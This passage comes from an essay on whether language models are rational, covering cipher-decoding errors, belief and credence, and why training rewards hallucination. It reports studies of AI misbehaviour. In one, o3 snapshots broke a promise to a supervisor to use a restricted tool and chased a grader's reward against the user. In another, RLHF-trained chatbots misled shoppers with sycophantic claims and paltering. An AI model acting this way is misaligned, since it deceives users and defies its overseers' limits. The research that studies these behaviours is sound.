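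McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were written in a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability ones and 13% of the low-probability ones. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. As the researchers had predicted, the probability of the input mattered less than that of the output.

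The frequency of the task also had an effect. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, whereas a shift of 12 is rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The mistake is fluent English, as the theory predicts. Trouble identifying letters probably doesn't explain it, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test.

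McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that extra training in solving problems had reduced these effects in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but had not removed them. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It had little trouble with rare tasks until the researchers made them harder, for example by asking it to put a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". Current models may be so accurate on such tasks that their scores hide any remaining effect. Even o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms, whether from the first letters of words or the second, but it used far more tokens for the second, rarer version.

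These experiments are good evidence that next-token training shapes the models' errors, but much weaker evidence that the errors are rational. When a text presents a coded message and then its solution, the solution is usually correct, so an ideal predictor would decode the message correctly. GPT-4's line about the apocalypse was therefore a bad prediction as well as a bad decoding. The probability of the output affects the answer only because the network's estimates are inexact.

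A defender could instead argue that language models are boundedly optimal. A network of limited size may achieve its lowest average loss by handling common cases well and rare ones badly, in which case the errors result from a sensible compromise. This is plausible, but the cipher experiments don't establish it. That would require evidence that no other network of the same size could do better.

### Is everything rational for some goal?

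The view may seem to imply that no behaviour is irrational, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. A chatbot that answered every question with "banana" would be rational if its goal were to write "banana". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's definition of irrationality is meant to allow for behaviour that no goal would justify, but taken literally it allows for none, because a goal like the chatbot's could justify any behaviour.

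The definition therefore needs a limit on which goals count. A natural limit, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi don't state, is that we must be able to identify the goal independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Next-token loss passes this test. Developers choose the formula before training begins, they can measure how well a model does, and some models do badly. The cipher experiments show that researchers can also use the formula to predict errors. The banana goal fails the test because it was inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and it predicts nothing else.

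This limit is harder to enforce after post-training, when prediction, human approval, harmlessness and correct mathematics may all be goals. A defender can probably find a goal that fits whatever the model does. Repeating a myth is good prediction, giving way to a user may win approval, and refusing to answer avoids harm. To offer more than an after-the-fact rationalization, the defender has to name the stage of training responsible for the behavior and predict how the model would behave without it.

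### Whether the goal belongs to the model

Even a goal fixed in advance may be the developers' and not the model's. Training doesn't guarantee that the network will represent the loss or reward, or aim at it. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the measure by which a system learns from the states it tries to bring about. The two can also differ in people, who acquire most of their aims through feedback. A pupil who gets gold stars for tidy work may come to care about tidiness, about the stars or about neither. If a model doesn't aim at predicting text, its success at prediction isn't a sign of rationality.

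One could reply that talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe behaviour. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's motivations this way, as a summary of its inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions, without any claim about mechanisms inside the network. Generative rationality then remains a useful tool for researchers, but if "rational" means only that a goal is useful for predicting what a system does, a thermostat is rational too.

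Better support comes from evidence that some models act on beliefs about what training rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

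The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it had been taught the grader rewarded.

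A shorter account of the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a clear example of perceived irrationality. A user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model decided in its chain of thought to satisfy the grader and answered "4". To the user this is a baffling mistake, but it makes sense to anyone who has read the metadata and the chain of thought.

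This is the best evidence that a training signal can become something like a model's own goal. But OpenAI never released these snapshots, and the trend appeared only on some coding and honesty tasks. The experiment also concerns the grader's reward in reinforcement learning. It gives no reason to think that models aim to minimize next-token loss, which is what generative rationality is about.

### Human biases and evolution

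If training excuses a model's errors, evolution might excuse people's errors too. McCoy and colleagues make this comparison to explain errors, not to excuse them. A taste for fatty food was useful when calories were scarce but is harmful now that doughnuts and ice cream are easy to get. People are prone to back pain partly because the mammalian body evolved for life on four legs. The habit of ignoring base rates might have a similar history, and one side in the "rationality wars" defends human biases as sensible shortcuts.

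But explaining where an error came from doesn't make the answer correct. Nearly all the students in Luxembourg got the HIV question wrong, and a patient who made the same mistake would be badly misled about her own health, however useful the shortcut had been to her ancestors. Anyone who calls her reasoning irrational for this reason can't excuse a chatbot's identical mistake merely by pointing to its training.

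A defender of the models who wants to treat the two cases differently needs to find a relevant difference between them. The most obvious one is that the patient has goals of her own. She wants to know whether she is infected, and her mistake frustrates that goal regardless of what evolution favoured. A language model may not want to know anything. But if it has no goals or beliefs of its own, there is reason to doubt that standards of rationality apply to it at all, and if they don't, it is neither rational nor irrational.

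## The view that standards of rationality may not apply to language models

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that some language models are arational and that others may be subject to the same standards of rationality as people. Which group a model belongs to depends on whether it has beliefs, because a model without beliefs isn't irrational when it contradicts itself.

They distinguish representational rationality, which depends on such internal states, from deflationary rationality, a looser sense in which even a working toaster is rational. Generative rationality is deflationary, so a model could excel at its training task and still be arational in the representational sense.

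### What beliefs are for

The argument has four steps:

1. Standards of coherence apply to beliefs, not to stored information of any kind.
2. Beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
3. The internal states of a purely pretrained model aim at matching the training text.
4. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, and the standards don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues explain the aim of truth by comparing belief with imagination. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't, but someone who believes it makes a mistake, even if the belief gives her useful confidence in the kitchen.

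Hofweber and colleagues don't need to deny, as some critics of language models do, that anything inside a network represents the world. They grant that a network may build a model of the world because this helps it to predict text. But if a false, simpler model predicted the text better, the network would work better with it, and the model's falsity would not be a defect, as it would be in a belief.

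On this account, people should avoid contradictions because they learn from a world that contains none. A pretrained network learns from internet text, which is full of contradictions, so requiring it to be consistent would conflict with its task of predicting that text.

Further training can change the function of a model's internal states. If raters reward truthful answers, RLHF favours states that help the model give them, and truth becomes part of the states' function. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect by making the states respond to what is in front of it. Training on text that developers selected for being true might also do this. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns what the states are supposed to do, not how well they do it.

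Under that last condition, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs. The developers of one might have chosen its training text because it was true, while the developers of the other collected the same text by luck. Both networks would give the same answers to every question, so anyone who thinks that beliefs explain behaviour will find this difference hard to accept.

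A similar argument seems to threaten human beliefs. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and truth was useful only as a means to that. One could reply that an animal's picture of a nearby predator helps it survive because the picture is true, which makes truth part of the picture's function. Similarly, storing the fact that Paris is the capital of France may help a network predict text because it is true. Training on text that repeats popular myths does reward some false representations, but evolution also rewards some useful errors, such as mistaking a stick for a snake.

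In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding, from the fact that pretraining minimises prediction error, that models only predict tokens. Anyone who reasons this way leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Hofweber and colleagues avoid the crude version of this fallacy because they allow for world models and post-training. But they use the training objective to determine what counts as an error in a pretrained network, which is the most disputable part of their argument.

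### A formula for credence

If some models do have beliefs, a researcher still needs a way to measure how strong they are. Hofweber and colleagues turn token probabilities into credences by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and all the ways it might dissent:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

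Suppose the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model gives a total probability of 0.6 to replies that assent and 0.2 to replies that dissent. The remaining 0.2 goes to replies that do neither, such as refusals. The credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent keeps refusals from being counted as doubt. A quicker approximation counts only "yes" and "no".

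The formula leaves out replies like "I am quite sure that p". A model should say that only if its credence in p is already high, and researchers can't check whether it meets this standard if the reply itself helps to determine the credence.

Nothing in the formula makes a model's credences in p and not-p add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues left this out deliberately, because a definition that guaranteed coherence would make incoherence impossible to detect. To explain why the two numbers *should* add up to 1, they use a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It relies on the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital and 0.45 that it is not:

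| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second row is more accurate whichever city is the capital. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the truth is. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even before it knows what the truth is, while a system that aims only at matching text has no such reason.

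The formula captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, the belief that a model's answers express. It fails for a model that can lie, because it would measure the lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to detect lying, checks for beliefs that stay the same across related questions, and larger models pass these checks more often. The checks make it less likely that a single odd answer will mislead the researchers, but a model that told the same lie every time would still pass.

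Even with a good measure, inconsistent answers are hard to interpret. Pretraining on contradictory text and later training for truthfulness place different requirements on a model, and a contradiction may violate one while satisfying the other. To separate them, Hofweber and colleagues pretrained a new model on partly synthetic text whose consistency they controlled. Its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. The researchers take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms have some effect on models, but a network that only matched its training text should show the same pattern.

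They also doubt that Bayes' rule applies to current models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They discuss only changes of belief that developers impose by retraining or editing the network. However, a user's message can change a model's answers without changing its weights, and such messages often contain relevant information. If messages count as evidence, a model can be at fault for giving way to them too easily.

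### Indifference to truth

A more sweeping denial starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Hicks, Humphries and Slater with distinguishing two kinds of language-model bullshit. "Soft" bullshit is indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.

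Hicks and his co-authors defend the soft version with a dilemma. Either a chatbot has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or its intentions match its design, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. In both cases it is indifferent to truth. Its many correct answers don't count against this, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text and a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that an accurate process has gone wrong, whereas a model produces its true and false statements in the same way.

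The soft version supports the view that models are arational. The hard version does not, because a speaker who intends to mislead has goals, and probably beliefs about the audience, and standards of rationality apply to such states. A student who bluffs through an exam is indifferent to truth, and we criticise him for it because those standards apply to him.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If the argument is right, two answers from a chatbot can't strictly contradict each other, because neither states anything. People can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

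The dilemma about intentions is less convincing for current chatbots than for purely pretrained models. It is fair to say that pretraining aims to imitate human text, but post-training can reward other things, including truth. Whether it does in practice also matters to Hofweber and colleagues, who are uncertain about it. Their conclusion treats RLHF as training for truthfulness, but earlier in the paper they admit that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

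### What a reward for approval does

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding a chatbot for the user's immediate satisfaction. They used a virtual shop in which a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. Each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios had three versions, making 3,600 cases. In one version the chatbot was told that the cheapest product had the feature, in another that it lacked the feature, and in the third it was not told either way. The researchers compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

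| What the model knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

One customer wanted an OLED television, but the chatbot, Llama-2-7b, had no information about the type of screen on two of the televisions. Before RLHF, it told the customer so. After RLHF, it replied that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are selling points of OLED screens.

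These numbers show that the model's statements had drifted away from its information, but not whether it had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability of the first token of each answer as its internal belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's internal belief in each statement and whether it asserts or denies the statement to the customer. Suppose the model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and another five a probability of 0.1. If it asserts the first five and denies the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts three of the others, the index is 0.5. If it asserts four from each group, its beliefs make no difference to its claims, so r is 0 and the index is 1. A perfect liar,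 who asserts only what he disbelieves, also scores 0, which fits Frankfurt's remark that liars keep track of the truth.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model was no longer committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The share of responses that users rated perfect rose to more than 80%. The model also engaged in more paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Paltering became nearly twice as harmful to users' purchases, making it the most damaging of the four kinds of bullshit in the study.

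The experiment undermines any general claim that RLHF makes a model aim at truth. The effect of RLHF depends on what the raters reward and what they can check. These raters were judging a product whose features they couldn't see, so the conditions were close to ideal for producing a sycophantic model. The conditions are different when raters look up the facts, or when a developer uses a program to check mathematical answers. The program rewards the correct answer whatever anyone believes, which is a closer connection to truth than the one Hofweber and colleagues had in mind.

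The index is harder to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. If the model can still pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test, something inside it keeps track of the facts even when its sales talk doesn't reflect them. The model then seems more like a system that knows a product's faults and doesn't mention them than like one without beliefs. A sceptic could reply that the multiple-choice answers are outputs too, and that the model plays an exam candidate in one setting and a salesman in the other, so neither set of answers reveals what the model itself believes.

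### Playing characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this idea for base models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A chatbot's conversation usually begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, and the network continues it with what such a character would plausibly say. Any opinions belong to the character rather than the network. The network maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than a single one, and each new sentence narrows the range.

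They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, which it couldn't do if it had chosen one at the start.

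The account also distinguishes three kinds of falsehood by how they behave when a researcher repeats the question:

- A model that is making things up gives widely different answers.
- A model with outdated information keeps giving the same wrong answer. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018.
- A model in the role of a deceiver may be consistent with one listener and change its story for another. A dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

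The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai clearly belong to the first kind.

On this account, many contradictions are no more irrational than those of an actor who plays Othello one night and Iago the next. If a model writes a horoscope and then an article that debunks astrology, the two texts conflict, but nobody believes both. The explanation is much weaker for contradictions within a single answer. When Llama 2 7b wrote that switching doors both would and wouldn't make a difference in the Monty Hall problem, it was playing one assistant throughout. One could say that the role changed partway through, but if the account allows this whenever a contradiction appears, no contradiction could count against it.

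Characters can also be irrational. Othello believes Iago on little evidence, and audiences judge him for it although he never existed. If the helpful assistant is the only character that users meet, they can judge its reasoning in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account. They also leave open whether their account still holds after post-training, which may make the network harder to distinguish from the character it plays.

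### Replies in defence of belief

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs, desires and knowledge, and that much of the opposition to this view rests on two fallacies. The first is to describe how a model works and conclude that it is "just" that, as in the common claim that chatbots are just autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. The second, the "Performance–Existence Fallacy", is to treat a model's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind. Children invent facts and give irrelevant answers, yet no one doubts that they have beliefs. Aliens with perfect recall would make the same mistake if they denied that people have minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

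This is a good reply to anyone who infers from hallucinations alone that a model believes nothing. It doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, whose argument is about what internal states are for, not how often a model errs. The comparison with children doesn't show that models have beliefs either, because we have evidence besides what children say that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever's positive case begins from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. A sceptic will say this assumes what they need to prove.

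Their position also makes it easier to accuse language models of irrationality, because a system with beliefs can have contradictory ones. The title of their chapter on hallucinations refers to "other irrational behavior by LLMs".

Other defenders are more selective. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, programs that combine a language model with other components and store information such as plans in ordinary sentences, can have beliefs according to many philosophical theories of belief, though they may not under theories that require an internal organisation like ours. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for two ingredients of a mind: internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find good evidence of the first but consider the evidence on the second inconclusive.

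Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide new evidence on the second. They start from interpretationism, the theory that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this theory, it doesn't matter what the system's internal states are for. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. They used 16 prompts for each case. In some, they asked the model how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf. In others, they asked it for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out, or offered it a bet.

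If a model has a belief about the player, a single number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Inferring a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the method to two of the fields and applied it to the third. A thermostat is also predictable, but it does only one thing, whereas these models' answers were predictable across different fields.

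Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A model that convincingly imitated a careful forecaster would produce the same pattern. The experiment also doesn't test the distinction Hofweber and colleagues make between base and post-trained models, because it didn't compare any base model with its post-trained version. If the base model's answers fitted a single number equally well, training for truthfulness would seem much less important for having beliefs.

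The weaker models were harder to predict, so more contradictions may not mean more irrationality. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should usually be true where one would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across different subjects and guide what the system does. If a system must be coherent to have beliefs, then one that constantly contradicts itself has none and is arational, and only a fairly coherent system can be irrational. The smallest Llama 2, which did worst on the psychologists' puzzles, may therefore be a poorer candidate for irrationality than a recent model that makes one glaring mistake.

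It also matters who or what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases per field in five separate attempts, and asked for a probability five times after each attempt. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, though attempts by the same model had a good deal in common. A conflict between two conversations may therefore be more like a disagreement between two people with the same education than one person contradicting themselves. This comparison doesn't excuse a capable model that contradicts itself within one conversation.

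## Whether training rewards confident guessing

When asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 invented three different dates instead of saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain such errors in two steps. Pretraining produces them even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training then fails to remove them because the tests that developers care about give no credit for admitting ignorance.

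### Errors from true text

The claim about pretraining needs a proof because a model can avoid errors entirely, either by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting documents from an error-free training set. Both kinds of model are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution of the text. The proof has to show that a model that does reasonably well at that task will also produce falsehoods.

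Kalai and colleagues get there by comparing writing with sorting. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, half of the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can do the sorting: it accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. The theorem then says that

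error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

- The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- The misclassification rate is the share of items that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible errors. A question about a birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.005.
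- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The sorter can go wrong in two ways, and each leads to false output. It accepts a falsehood when the model gives that falsehood a probability above the threshold, and the model will sometimes write it. Suppose instead that the sorter rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text. Unless the model is miscalibrated, about 30% of its own output must also be statements below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, since there are few true statements below the threshold and each has a tiny probability. The rest is false. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the items.

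If a man's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model with no other information about it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. With δ at 0, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

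A model that answers "I don't know" about this man makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If texts about birthdays always give a date, such a model has a δ of 1, and the lower limit drops below zero. Abstaining is therefore possible, but the model then matches the text less closely.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 60% of a model's output but only 50% of the training text. Scaling down the probabilities of those statements would reduce the loss, and training is good at finding such simple improvements. δ equals the slope of the loss as those probabilities are scaled up or down, so it is zero where the loss is lowest. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 fit this. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. The theorem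 is therefore much more informative about base models than about the chatbots that people use.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow patterns and others don't. In OpenAI's announcement of the research, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled examples, a network can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph. Spelling follows patterns, which is why large models rarely misspell words, but people's birthdays don't.

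For facts without a pattern, the theory gives a way to estimate the error rate. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The "singleton rate" is then 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The model may well remember the 200 birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 20%. The model can't know a birthday it never saw, but if it is calibrated, it will usually give a date when asked for one.

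The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ at 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 19%. With a million, it is only about 8%, so the 20% rule is an approximation for large bodies of text. The approximation is good because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that errs at almost exactly the singleton rate. The result assumes that people ask about birthdays as often as the text mentions them, so users who ask more often about obscure people will see more errors.

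Other errors arise because a model can't represent a pattern that does exist. In the 1980s and 1990s, language models often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of" in both. If the two openings are equally common, it will fail to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar limitation when it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because its input was the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out in its chain of thought and finds one D. Better models can eliminate this kind of error, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the model's data.

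### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, because developers judge models by tests that award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. If a model is 60% confident, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so abstaining never scores better on average than guessing.

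A penalty for errors changes this. For a model with confidence c and a penalty of k points,

expected score of a guess = c − k × (1 − c)

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

| Penalty for an error | Guess at 20% confidence | Guess at 60% | Guess at 95% | Guessing pays above |
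|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 | 90% |

An examiner sets the threshold at t by making the penalty for a wrong answer t / (1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but this formula gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

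Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still score an honest "I don't know" lower than a passable answer with invented details.

A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI's announcement concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument therefore depends on developers tuning their models for high scores and preferring the versions that get them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may provide a more direct link. If a program gives a reward of 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can earn a reward but "I don't know" can't, as in an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. The defence of guessing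 as rational for the model is strongest under this kind of training.

### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. OpenAI's comparison of two small models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, shows how much that distinction can matter. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

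| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it also made almost three times as many errors, and three out of four of its answers were wrong.

Reasoning alone evidently doesn't explain the newer model's restraint, because o4-mini is a reasoning model too and it almost never abstained. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had reported that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than the GPT-4o models did, and suggested that they might be using the extra thought to recognise what they didn't know. But a model evidently won't always use it that way if nothing in training favours doing so.

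*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that does penalise errors. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, from law to software, and models may not look anything up. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer earns 0. The overall score is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

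Only three of the 36 models in the first round, in late 2025, scored above zero. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but got about half of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but the best score (4.8) because it made fewer errors.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

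hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model *failed to answer correctly*, not among all its answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, gets 5% wrong and declines to answer 5% has a rate of 50%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, but it was right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 22%. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and is a poor guide to how often a user will get a false one.

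### Rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the easiest questions in October 2026, so scores on versions 1 and 1.1 aren't comparable.

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 | 55% |
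| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 4% |

The two figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from Artificial Analysis' scoreboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives the model an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The model must therefore have been wrong on about 12% of all the questions, out of the 21% that it did not answer correctly.

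Models know far more than they did in 2025, but how they respond when they're unsure of an answer has improved much less. The clear exception is Gemini 4 Carbon, which almost never guessed wrongly but gave fewer correct answers as a result. The three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon can't have been right on more than about 65% of the questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had predicted something like this. A model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to work out how likely its answer is to be right.

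More capable models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate. Those rates imply that its share of wrong answers rose by about 1.8 points too, so its net score didn't change even though its accuracy improved. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

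All these figures are for models answering from memory, without search. A chatbot that can look things up will make fewer errors of this kind, but when the search finds nothing, it still has to either guess or decline to answer.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

If a model can't tell what it knows from what it doesn't, no scoring rule will make it abstain on the right questions. There is good evidence that models can tell, at least in part, including GPT-4's probabilities before reinforcement learning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 research that found larger models to be reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and able to evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it runs, help predict whether an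 answer is right.

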